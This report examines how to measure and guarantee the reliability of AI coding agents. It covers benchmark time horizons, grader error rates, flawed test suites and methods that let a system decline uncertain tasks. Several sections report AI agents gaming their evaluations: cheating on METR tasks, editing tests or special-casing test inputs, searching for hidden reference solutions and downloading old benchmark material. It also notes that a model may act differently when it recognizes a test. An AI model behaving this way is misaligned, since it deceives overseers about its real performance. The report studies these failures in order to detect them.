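How cheating is scored can change the result more than any of this. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

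METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. One of the new tasks was to design an AI evaluation, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. A low failure rate on tasks that a program can grade is thus poor evidence of reliability in work that requires judgment, such as choosing what to build.

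### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

Few people would let an agent work unsupervised if it failed half the time, so a 99% horizon would be more useful than a 50% one. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. The zero-failure test requires essentially the same number, 299. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could have label errors, such as broken graders or unfair instructions. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and every agent's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

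The alternative is to extrapolate from the 50% horizon. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model for this, in which an agent has a constant *hazard*. For each additional minute of human time that a task takes, the agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), just as a radioactive atom with half-life h has that chance of surviving for time t. Setting this equal to 0.99 gives

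t = h × ln(1/0.99) / ln 2 ≈ h/69.

GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, would have a 99% horizon of two minutes.

Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon that is 32% of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 that would be almost four hours, but METR's figures give about 70 minutes. A logistic curve through METR's 50% and 80% horizons would give a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, while Ord's model gives about 10 minutes. These estimates differ by a factor of 30 because they depend mostly on the choice of curve, which the data barely constrain at 99%.

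GPT-5's failures also don't fit a single constant hazard. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. All six runs of a task therefore agreed on about two thirds of the tasks, compared with about 3% if each run had been a coin toss. This implies a correlation r of roughly two thirds or more, a little above the value in the example of 40 tasks.

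Ord's model could still be right about each task separately, with a different hazard for each. The 99% horizon would then be at most h/69, provided short tasks have the same range of hazards as long ones, because the tasks with the highest hazards would cause failures even at short lengths and bring success below 99% at a shorter task length. METR also tried a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change with task length. It predicted results on unseen families of tasks about as well as the logistic curve did.

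Giving the agent shorter tasks would reliably make it safer if every minute of work carried the same risk, but if there are certain tasks it can't do, users need to find out which ones.

### Are newer agents more reliable?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, examined whether agents have become more dependable as they have become more capable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with release dates from early 2024 to mid-2026, and calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

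- consistency, or whether repeated runs have similar outcomes, actions and costs
- robustness to reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats
- predictability, or whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, meaning how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm follows.

Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the tools' inputs and outputs. Over 24 months of releases, the overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, improved much less than accuracy did. Most agents coped well with faulty tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded, which is a problem for a company whose staff word requests differently.

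An agent can score high on these reliability metrics and still fail often. For a task on which an agent succeeds with probability q, Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as (2q − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. An agent that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time falls from 1 to 0. Consistency may therefore have improved slowly partly because agents now sometimes solve tasks they used to fail every time.

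The two benchmarks also involve little coding. GAIA, on which reliability barely improved, has 165 questions for a general assistant that can browse the web, handle files and run code. τ-bench, on which the gains were moderate, simulates customer service for an airline. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Even a perfect score on 26 tasks could only support an upper limit of 11% on the failure rate. The study is a good reason to test coding agents with reworded requests and altered tools, but we can't use it to estimate how often they would fail.

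### Differences between the test and real use

If an agent saw a benchmark's tasks or their solutions during training, its score partly reflects memory, and it will find new tasks harder. To check for this, METR removed the 34 tasks in its suite whose texts and solutions are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR traced nearly all of the drop to a few tasks about optimizing AI software, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at, and concluded that a handful of tasks can change the result substantially. A tester can avoid this problem by using private tasks, or tasks written after the model's training ended.

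Benchmark tasks also tend to be tidier than real work. METR's are self-contained and come with clear instructions, whereas an employee often has to know the history of a codebase or ask a colleague what a request means. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying only on automatic tests. Developers also train models heavily on tasks that a program can grade, so METR considers it hard to build a gradable benchmark that doesn't overestimate real-world performance at least slightly. The type of work matters even more. In one comparison, METR found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

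*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark horizons are estimates converted from a general index of AI capabilities, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Still, a gap this large is a strong reason to sample a company's own work before relying on a published score.

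The model and its tools may change after the test, so Pan and colleagues call for fresh tests after each change. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend repeating tests over time, because reliability can decline unnoticed. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently there than in real use, and a larger sample of similar tests would not correct for this.

A company can avoid much of the mismatch by grading a random sample of the agent's live work. Those tasks come from the current operational profile and use the current tools, and nobody has picked them because they are easy to grade. At 25 graded tasks a week, establishing a 1% upper limit on the failure rate takes 12 weeks without a failure, and the model and tools must stay the same for that time. If the vendor changes the model in the tenth week, the results from the first nine weeks are evidence about the old model.

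## Deciding whether the code is correct

A company that grades 25 live tasks a week has to tell correct code from wrong code, and the limits calculated so far assume that the grader makes no mistakes. Testers use the word *oracle* for whatever decides whether an output is correct, such as a test suite, a human reviewer, another AI model or a specification. The *oracle problem* is that most software has no oracle that is both trustworthy and easy to use. Anyone can check a sorting program by confirming that its output is in order and that nothing is missing, but no such check exists for a request to make an export page less confusing. Even a precise request usually leaves some cases undefined, unless it comes with a formal specification that a computer can check.

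### What grading errors do to a claim

Let a be the share of correct programs that a grader rejects, and b the share of wrong programs that it accepts. If an agent's true failure probability is p, its observed failure rate is

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

The first term counts wrong programs that the grader catches. The second counts correct programs that it rejects.

Suppose a is 2% and the agent is perfect. Then p is 0, but q, the apparent failure rate, is 2%. The agent has only a 0.24% chance (0.98²⁹⁹) of completing 299 tasks with no apparent failures. A longer test that allows some failures doesn't help, because the test of 1,693 tasks allows ten and this agent would average 34. Nobody can demonstrate 99% reliability from this grader's verdicts as they stand.

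A grader that accepts wrong code makes the agent look more reliable than it is. If b is 50%, the grader detects only half of the agent's failures. A clean run of 299 tasks then shows that q is at most 1%, but p could be as high as 2%. Lowering the limit on p to 1% takes 598 clean tasks. In general, the limit on p is 1/(1 − b) times the limit on q, so if the grader accepts 90% of wrong programs, the limit on p is ten times the limit on q.

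False rejections are fairly easy to fix, because a good agent has few rejected programs and an expert can re-examine them all. Wrongly accepted programs are much harder to find, because they are mixed in with hundreds of correct ones. An expert can recheck a random sample of the accepted programs, but must check 299 and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that at most 1% are wrong. The evidence then comes almost entirely from the expert's checks, so the original grader has saved little work.

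The alternative is to measure a and b separately and correct for them. Solving the formula for p gives

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the same idea to pass-or-fail decisions by moving the threshold. If a is 2% and b is 50%, a 1% limit on p becomes a 2.48% limit on q.

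This works better for average scores than for small failure rates. A perfect agent has a q of 2%. To distinguish that from 2.48% and give the agent a 90% chance of passing, a tester would need roughly 8,200 tasks, compared with 299 if the grader were perfect. The tester also needs a very precise estimate of a. An estimate from 1,000 correct programs has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap between 2% and 2.48%.

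Measuring b requires programs known to be wrong. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) collects correct and incorrect solutions to the same tasks and runs each test suite on both. But b depends on the kinds of mistakes in the collection, and a new agent may make different ones. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied agents that handle customer transactions, an AI judge caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If b is known to be 80%, a clean record still limits the error rate, but the limit is five times higher than it would be if the check caught every error, and if b is unknown and could be close to 100%, a clean record gives no limit.

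### Two audits of benchmark tests

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from problems that users reported in open-source projects. It grades an agent's fix with the tests that accompanied the developers' own fix. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4%). OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks are sound, 16% of the benchmark is flawed.

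In 49 of the tasks, the tests require details that the description doesn't mention. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests check for features that nobody asked for. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.

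OpenAI also found that models had memorized some of the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description did not mention, and the software version that introduced it. The agent in the earlier example failed only 3 of the 500 tasks, so it would have passed at least 79 of the 82 flawed ones, which would be better evidence of memory than of reliability.

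OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal in coding evaluations from noise* reports that scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and engineers in a separate review, five per task, judged 249 broken.

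If every broken task rejected correct code, no agent could score much above 70%. Models that reached 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests that are too weak, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis also caught models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, and then dropped SWE-bench Pro.

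These flaws matter more as agents improve. Suppose a grader rejects 2% of correct programs and catches every wrong one. About 2% of its rejections are mistakes when an agent fails half its tasks, but about 66% are mistakes when an agent fails 1% of them. A test suite can therefore be accurate enough to rank mediocre agents but not accurate enough to show that an excellent one fails less than 1% of the time.

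### Wrong code that passes its tests

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews PatchDiff, a study of 877 AI-written patches (code changes) that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. PatchDiff first ran all of the developers' available tests, which exposed 68 wrong patches (7.8%). It then generated new tests to compare each patch's behavior with that of the developers' own fix, and found suspicious differences in 260 patches, including 215 that the developers' tests had not caught.

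A bug report may allow several behaviors, so a difference isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

The 7.8% is the share of accepted patches that are wrong, whereas b is the share of wrong patches that the grader accepts. If the grader accepts all of an agent's patches, the first share equals the agent's failure probability. If that share were 7.8%, the agent would fail about one task in 13 but have no recorded failures.

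*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a wrong patch that passed its official test. In the web framework Django, a command meant to flush output (send it on immediately) had no effect. An AI model's patch made every write flush the output but left the command broken. The official test writes some text, calls the flush command, writes again, and then checks whether any flush took place. The writes caused flushes, so the test passed. Running the test more times would not distinguish this patch from a correct one, because both pass every time. The patch also caused a *regression*, a new fault in something that worked before, because it crashes on outputs that support writing but not flushing.

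### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026 METR published a comparison of automatic tests with human reviewers. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have declined to merge about half of the changes that passed the tests.

That figure is already adjusted for the maintainers' strictness. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and approved only 68%. If all 47 were good, then a is 32% for a human reviewer, sixteen times the rate that made the perfect agent fail.

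The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons. Some didn't fix the problem, some broke other code, and some were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two kinds failed to do the job, so the study doesn't show that half of test-passing code is wrong. A company should decide in advance whether poor style counts as failure. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 did not pass many more reviews than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected changes had only quality problems.

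The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas a human developer normally would. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and doesn't present the result as a limit on what agents can do. The maintainers also had to review the code without the projects' usual automated checks.

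### Agents checking their own work

Coding agents can test their code before submitting it, but their decision to submit is weak evidence that the code works. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, and 44% passed the tests. On 19 of the tasks, all five of its patches failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in 50% of runs but submitted in only 70%, partly because it ran out of steps on some tasks where GPT-5 would have submitted something.

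The five failed patches for a task tended to resemble each other, which suggests that the agent misread the task the same way each time. In one task, the correct fix was to remove an automatic data conversion, but GPT-5 and Claude both kept the conversion and added a warning in all five runs. On eight tasks, every model failed in every run. Mehta attributes this to misleading bug reports, but given OpenAI's audit, some of the eight may have bad tests.

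Mehta also gave the agents reports of bugs that were already fixed. The right response was to change nothing, yet all four models edited the correct code in at least 60% of runs.

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) examined how agents come to accept faulty code as correct. They gave agents 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, a method for calculating how structures bend and vibrate, and studied 249 submissions that failed independent checks.

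| Problem with the agent's own checks | Share of the 249 failed submissions |
|---|---|
| Left out relevant cases | 73.1% |
| Checked only general properties, such as symmetry | 70.3% |
| Shared an error with the code | 28.5% |
| Agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 12.0% |
| Agent edited the code after testing and didn't retest | 6.0% |
| Tolerances too loose to detect errors | 4.4% |

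A submission could have several problems. AI judges assigned the categories and at first disagreed about 145 of the cases, so the percentages are approximate. The individual examples are clear, though. Kimi K3's code used a material parameter incorrectly, and its calculation of the expected answers repeated the error, so the wrong code passed. GPT-5.6 Luna's test allowed an error larger than the movement the program was supposed to calculate, so a program that always returned zero would have passed.

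Writing good code and writing good tests also turned out to be different skills. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best single-attempt score for code, 87.1%, but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted the correct program and rejected all the faulty ones, compared with 82.6% of GPT-6 Astra's. Hamdi and colleagues paired the two models, with one writing the code and the other testing it without seeing the source. No program could be submitted without the tester's approval, but 16 of the 170 programs it approved were wrong.

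Security holes are especially easy to miss because ordinary tests don't include the unusual inputs an attacker would use. In one case in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to repair code that let outsiders run commands on a computer. It added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The code passed the tests because none of their inputs contained an attack. Across 1,030 runs, the researchers confirmed 170 security holes in code that had passed its functional checks, and in 52 of these cases the agent had introduced a new hole.

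All the runs used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and Bai and colleagues chose tasks to find varied failures, not to form a representative sample, so the resulting 16.5% does not estimate how often current agents do this. Attackers pose a more general problem for reliability claims, because a failure probability assumes that inputs follow the operational profile, but an attacker who finds one dangerous input can send it every time.

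### Gaming the tests

An agent that can see its tests can write code that passes them without solving the problem. In the crudest case, the program recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists subtler versions, such as code that behaves differently when it detects a test's file names. In one example, an agent added a branch to its code to match the settings of a test it could see. The paper also lists cases where the agent edits the tests or their expected outputs.

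Gaming the tests makes an earlier estimate of b unreliable. A test suite that catches half of honest mistakes may catch none of the faults in code written to pass that suite.

Testers usually hide some tests to catch code tailored to the visible ones. The agent works from the description and perhaps a few visible tests, and the tester then grades its code with tests the agent has never seen, which tailored code will tend to fail. A large gap between an agent's scores on visible and hidden tests is a sign of gaming or overfitting.

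Correct code can fail hidden tests if the description is incomplete. An agent that can read the tests would know to call its function `get_annotation`, but one that can't will fail if it chooses a different name. Hiding the tests therefore lowers b but can raise a.

Hidden tests can also be weak. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a program that strengthens them by creating plausible wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writing new tests to reject those patches. The program tries to avoid tests that depend on the details of the official fix, since these would reject other correct solutions.

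The tests must also be out of the agent's reach. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants solutions and grading tests where agents can find them and records whether the agents access them. Every recorded access is real, but agents may cheat in other ways, so the measured rate is a lower bound. In early runs by Hamdi and colleagues, agents searched outside their workspace for the reference solutions. The researchers then isolated the agents from those files but left them with internet access, and some agents downloaded material from an earlier version of the benchmark.

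### Disagreement between programs

Testers can find some errors without an oracle by asking an agent for several programs for the same task and comparing their outputs. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, and only one output can be correct, at least one program is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) use this fact to derive a lower bound on error in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*.

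For a given task, let E be the probability that a randomly generated program gives the wrong output on a randomly drawn input. Let I, the *incoherence*, be the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs on such an input. They can differ only if the first is wrong or the second is wrong, and each of these has probability E. Therefore

I ≤ 2E, or E ≥ I/2.

Suppose an agent misreads a rounding rule in 30% of the programs it writes for a task, and the rule matters for 10% of inputs. The error E is 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%. Two programs disagree if exactly one contains the mistake and the input triggers it, so the disagreement rate I is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 4.2%. Without knowing the correct answers, a tester could conclude that the error is at least half of I, or 2.1%. But if the agent misreads the rule every time, the error rises to 10% and the disagreement falls to zero.

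Valentin and colleagues tested the method with 16 models on two sets of short Python exercises. For each exercise, they generated ten programs and ran them on 1,000 inputs. On average, the programs disagreed on about two thirds of the exercises where a model made errors. Ranking the models by how often their programs disagreed gave almost the same order as ranking them by errors.

The method did much worse on some of the best models. The extended version, *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), shows that on one of the two sets, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest error rates, and disagreement revealed only 30% and 28% of the exercises they got wrong. Among exercises where a model's programs all agreed, the average error was still 5% on one set and 19% on the other. Raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased detection from 54% to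 81% on one set, so a low temperature can hide errors by making the programs more alike.

A reliability claim needs an upper limit on the failure rate, E, but incoherence, I, gives only a lower limit. Measuring I can disprove a claim with little effort, and a system could decline to answer when its programs disagree. But if a tester compares 299 fresh pairs of programs on random inputs and finds no differences, the result shows with 95% confidence only that I is at most 1%. It puts no upper limit on E, because an agent can make the same mistake every time, as GPT-5 seems to have done on many of the 19 tasks where all five of its patches failed.

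## Letting the system decline uncertain tasks

A coding agent that fails one task in ten may still be usable if it leaves uncertain tasks to people. The reliability claim then covers only the code it delivers, for example "at most 2% of delivered changes are wrong, at 95% confidence." Researchers call this approach *selective generation*. It needs a score that tends to be higher for correct code than for wrong code, and a threshold below which the system declines.

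The claim concerns errors as a share of answers, not of all tasks. Suppose a system answers 10% of its tasks and gets half of those wrong. It gives a wrong answer on only 5% of all tasks, but the code it does return has a 50% chance of being wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that some methods limit only the smaller figure and argues that the larger one is more useful in practice.

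### Setting the threshold

To choose a threshold, the tester works through four steps:

1. Choose a score, such as the share of repeated attempts that produce programs with the same behavior.
2. Run the agent on a fresh random sample of tasks, score every result and grade it. These tasks form the *calibration set*.
3. List some candidate thresholds, strictest first. For each, count the answers that score high enough and the wrong ones among them, and calculate a binomial upper limit on the error rate.
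4. Go down the list until a limit exceeds the target, and keep the last threshold that passed.

Suppose an agent gets 100 of 1,000 calibration tasks wrong, and the target is 2% at 95% confidence.

| Minimum score | Tasks answered | Wrong answers | Observed error | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 650 | 6 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 70% | 750 | 13 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
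| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 11.7% |

At a minimum score of 70%, the observed error is below 2% but its upper limit is not, so the tester keeps the minimum at 80%. The system will then answer about 65% of tasks. Of the 350 calibration tasks scoring below 80%, the agent got 94 wrong and 256 right, so most of the tasks sent to people are ones the agent had already done correctly.

Testing several candidate thresholds normally means dividing the permitted 5% error among them. Here each one can be tested at the full 5%, because the order is fixed in advance and testing stops at the first failure. To accept any bad threshold, a tester must accept the earliest bad one on the list, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

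*Learn then Test* (2021) generalizes this approach. For each candidate setting, the tester starts from the hypothesis that its error is above the target, and keeps the setting only if the calibration results reject that hypothesis. The approach is one of a family of *conformal* and related methods, which use graded examples to provide guarantees about a model's output without assuming anything about how the model works.

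Some loss of tasks is unavoidable. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. If the system would fail a share p of all tasks and the target is t, it must decline at least

(p − t) / (1 − t)

of them. The best possible score would remove only wrong answers, and this is how many it would have to remove. For p = 10% and t = 2%, the minimum is 8.2%. The system in the example declines 35% because its score is imperfect and because the calibration set is finite.

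A confidence score can be well calibrated, meaning that code scored 80% is correct 80% of the time, without helping a system decide which tasks to decline. A model that scored every program 90% and was right 90% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its scores to pick out the wrong programs. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested models that classify code and found that better calibration did not guarantee better decisions about what to decline. The benefit of declining more tasks also levelled off and became unstable, because a few mistakes with high scores have a large effect when few answers remain.

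### Selective code generation

*Selective Code Generation for Functional Guarantees* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2025) limits the *false discovery rate*, the share of delivered programs that are wrong. Its score is the average log-probability that the model assigned to the program's tokens (words or pieces of words) as it wrote them.

To grade thousands of programs without writing tests by hand, Jeong and colleagues used *fuzzing*, a security technique that normally finds crashes by running a program on many randomly altered inputs. They fuzzed each problem's reference solution, recorded at least 600 pairs of inputs and outputs, and checked whether the model's program gave the same outputs.

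Their definition of "correct" was loose. In the main experiments, a program had to match the reference on at least 65% of fuzzed inputs, according to a binomial limit with a 5% chance of error. Seven matches out of seven are enough to pass, because a program that matches only 65% of the time would do that well with probability 0.65⁷, or 4.9%. The algorithm kept adding inputs until the program passed or the number of inputs reached 150. If the final verdict reused those inputs, the true chance of passing a wrong program was above 5%, because testing could stop at a favorable moment.

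Jeong and colleagues aimed for a false discovery rate of at most 30%, with 90% confidence. They searched for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range of possible scores, and divided the permitted 10% chance of error among the steps. They also added 5 percentage points to the upper confidence limit on the false discovery rate to allow for grading errors, so the rate observed in calibration had to be below 25%. They repeated the procedure on 50 random splits of the data, each time calibrating on 80% of the problems and testing on the rest.

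| Model and problems | Error when answering everything | Error among answers | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, APPS | 43.1% | 22.4% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 20.7% | 4.9% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o, Mercury | 17.0% | 16.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4.1, APPS in C++ | 38.2% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4.1, APPS in Perl | 45.3% | 20.7% | 18.6% |

APPS, HumanEval and Mercury are collections of programming exercises. On Mercury, GPT-4o already met the target, so the method declined almost no tasks. The HumanEval result varied widely between splits because the set has only 164 problems.

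On APPS, the method roughly halved GPT-4o's error by declining two thirds of the problems. By Kotte's formula, a perfect score would have achieved the same error by declining only 27%. Other scores did worse, and the method failed to keep the error within its target when the score was the model's own stated confidence. For CodeLlama, an older open model, no threshold met the target.

### RisCoSet and partial programs

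A system can also return part of a program and leave the rest to a person. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called RisCoSet. It removes a branch of the program's syntax tree, a diagram in which each node is a piece of code such as a loop, an expression or a name, and returns what remains. This partial program represents every complete program that someone could make by filling the gap. RisCoSet guarantees that a correct program is among them for at least a chosen share of tasks.

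A single setting, λ, determines how much code RisCoSet removes, and a lower λ removes more. Each node's score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it, so less likely code has a higher score. RisCoSet removes as few nodes as it can while keeping the total score of the remaining nodes at or below λ.

Xu and colleagues use Learn Then Test to choose λ. Since most tasks have many correct solutions, they generate 20 extra programs for each calibration task and run the benchmark's tests to find the correct ones. A partial program is a miss if none of the known correct programs fits it. For each λ, they calculate the probability of getting the observed number of misses or fewer if the true miss rate were at the target, then multiply it by e (about 2.72) to make the test more cautious. The setting passes if the result is no more than the permitted chance of error,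 which is 10% for 90% confidence. With 250 calibration tasks, a 10% target miss rate and 90% confidence, a single setting passes with up to 16 misses. Xu and colleagues test λ from low to high and keep the highest value that passes.

The experiments covered three open models, Deepseek-Coder-33B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Llama3.1-70B, on HumanEval, on nearly 500 problems from a similar set called MBPP, and on 1,000 introductory problems from APPS. In each of 100 random splits, half the problems were used for calibration and half for testing. The average miss rate stayed within the target throughout.

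RisCoSet returns something for every task, but it removes parts of the program. With a 10% target on MBPP, about 92% of the partial programs could be completed correctly, but RisCoSet had removed about 82% of the nodes. Removing the entire program would always satisfy the guarantee, since an empty file can be completed into any program. At a 15% target, RisCoSet removed up to 24.5% less code than the best earlier method. The partial programs may help a programmer decide which part of a draft to rewrite, but a company couldn't run them unattended.

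*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Learn Then Test to decide when to decline a whole task. Its system, CodeRefuser, generates 64 programs and 64 tests for each task, discards tests that look invalid, and measures how much the programs agree. On MBPP with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, CodeRefuser met a 20% risk target by declining about 30% of tasks, while a score based on token probabilities required declining over 80%.

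That 20% is the probability that three attempts at a task all fail, averaged over all tasks, with each declined task counted as zero. It is therefore not an error rate among answers. If the average is 20% and the system answers 70% of tasks, the average over the answered tasks is 0.2/0.7, or 29%.

### Functional clustering

Functional clustering uses agreement between programs as a sign of correctness, much as Valentin and colleagues used disagreement as a sign of error. In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) generated 100 programs for each problem, 50 from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku. They ran every program on every one of a set of test inputs, which GPT-4o had written without expected outputs, and grouped the programs whose outputs were identical. If the largest group contained a large enough share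 of the programs, the system returned one of them, and otherwise it declined.

The method relies on correct programs behaving alike and programs with random mistakes behaving differently from one another. It therefore doesn't work for problems with several acceptable outputs. Ravuri and Amarasinghe removed seven such problems from their sample of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming-contest problems, leaving 212.

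The paper reports that the error rate of returned answers fell from about 65% to 2%, with 36.8% of problems answered. At a stricter threshold, the system answered 15.6% and made no errors. However, the 2% seems to be a share of all problems, which is how the paper defines the error rate when it compares models. The "1%" setting answered only about 54 problems. It must have given at least one wrong answer, because it answered more problems than the zero-error setting, and one wrong answer would already be nearly 2% of its answers. If the 2% means four wrong answers out of 212 problems, about 5% of the roughly 80 answers were wrong.

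That is still a large improvement on 65%, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on the error rate. Ravuri and Amarasinghe chose the thresholds on the same problems they used to report the results. Even if they had chosen them beforehand, the zero-error setting gave only about 33 answers, which would show only that the error rate is at most 8.7%, at 95% confidence.

The paper proves a guarantee about sampling noise, not about correctness. If 40% of the programs the models might write belong to one group, the chance that this group makes up 60% or more of a sample of 100 is at most about 0.03%. This bound shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. But if 90% of the programs share the same mistake, a larger sample makes the system more likely to return a program with that mistake.

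### Where the guarantees fail

The calibration results apply to new tasks only if the calibration tasks and the new tasks are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the combined set is equally likely. Independent random draws from the same operational profile satisfy this condition, and the binomial limits in these methods assume such draws. If a company calibrates on last year's requests and then moves to a new codebase, the results are no longer guaranteed to apply.

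Kotte tested whether a threshold calibrated on one dataset would meet its error target on another, using tasks such as extracting names from text and answering questions, but not coding. The threshold missed the target in 14 of 16 cases, and adjusting it as errors came in didn't fix this. A monitor that received the correct results safely certified none of the 16, but somebody had to supply those results. Zhou and colleagues had more success when they calibrated on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, but both sets consist of short Python exercises.

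Even with exchangeable tasks, the error limit is an average. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines risk as the expected loss over the whole distribution of test cases. Zhou and colleagues describe their guarantee as applying to any individual task, but the theorem behind it doesn't prove that. If database migrations make up 5% of a system's answers, a 2% error limit across all answers allows it to get 40% of the migrations wrong. A company that cares about migrations needs a separate calibration set for them.

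Grading errors also weaken the guarantees. When Jeong and colleagues left out their 5-point allowance for these errors, the system answered 46% of APPS problems instead of 34%, but it exceeded the 30% error target too often. To save effort, Xu and colleagues accepted some calibration programs as correct without running their tests. If up to 10% of these labels could be wrong, the guaranteed share of partial programs with a correct completion fell from 90% to 81%, and with 30% wrong it fell to 63%. Both corrections cover only the errors that the researchers modelled. If the benchmark's own tests accept wrong code, the guarantee is only that the delivered code will pass those tests.

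Agreement between programs is least reliable as a sign of correctness when the programs misread the task in the same way. On HumanEval, functional clustering returned four wrong answers. All four came from misunderstood prompts, and adding one clarifying sentence to each prompt fixed them. On LiveCodeBench, some programs agreed because they had all missed the same constraint.

Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, measured how common such agreement is. They generated six programs for each easy LiveCodeBench problem with each of two small models, GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B. Among problems where at least three of a model's six programs were wrong, five or more behaved identically and were wrong in 31% of cases for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. With three programs from each model, the figure fell to 6%.

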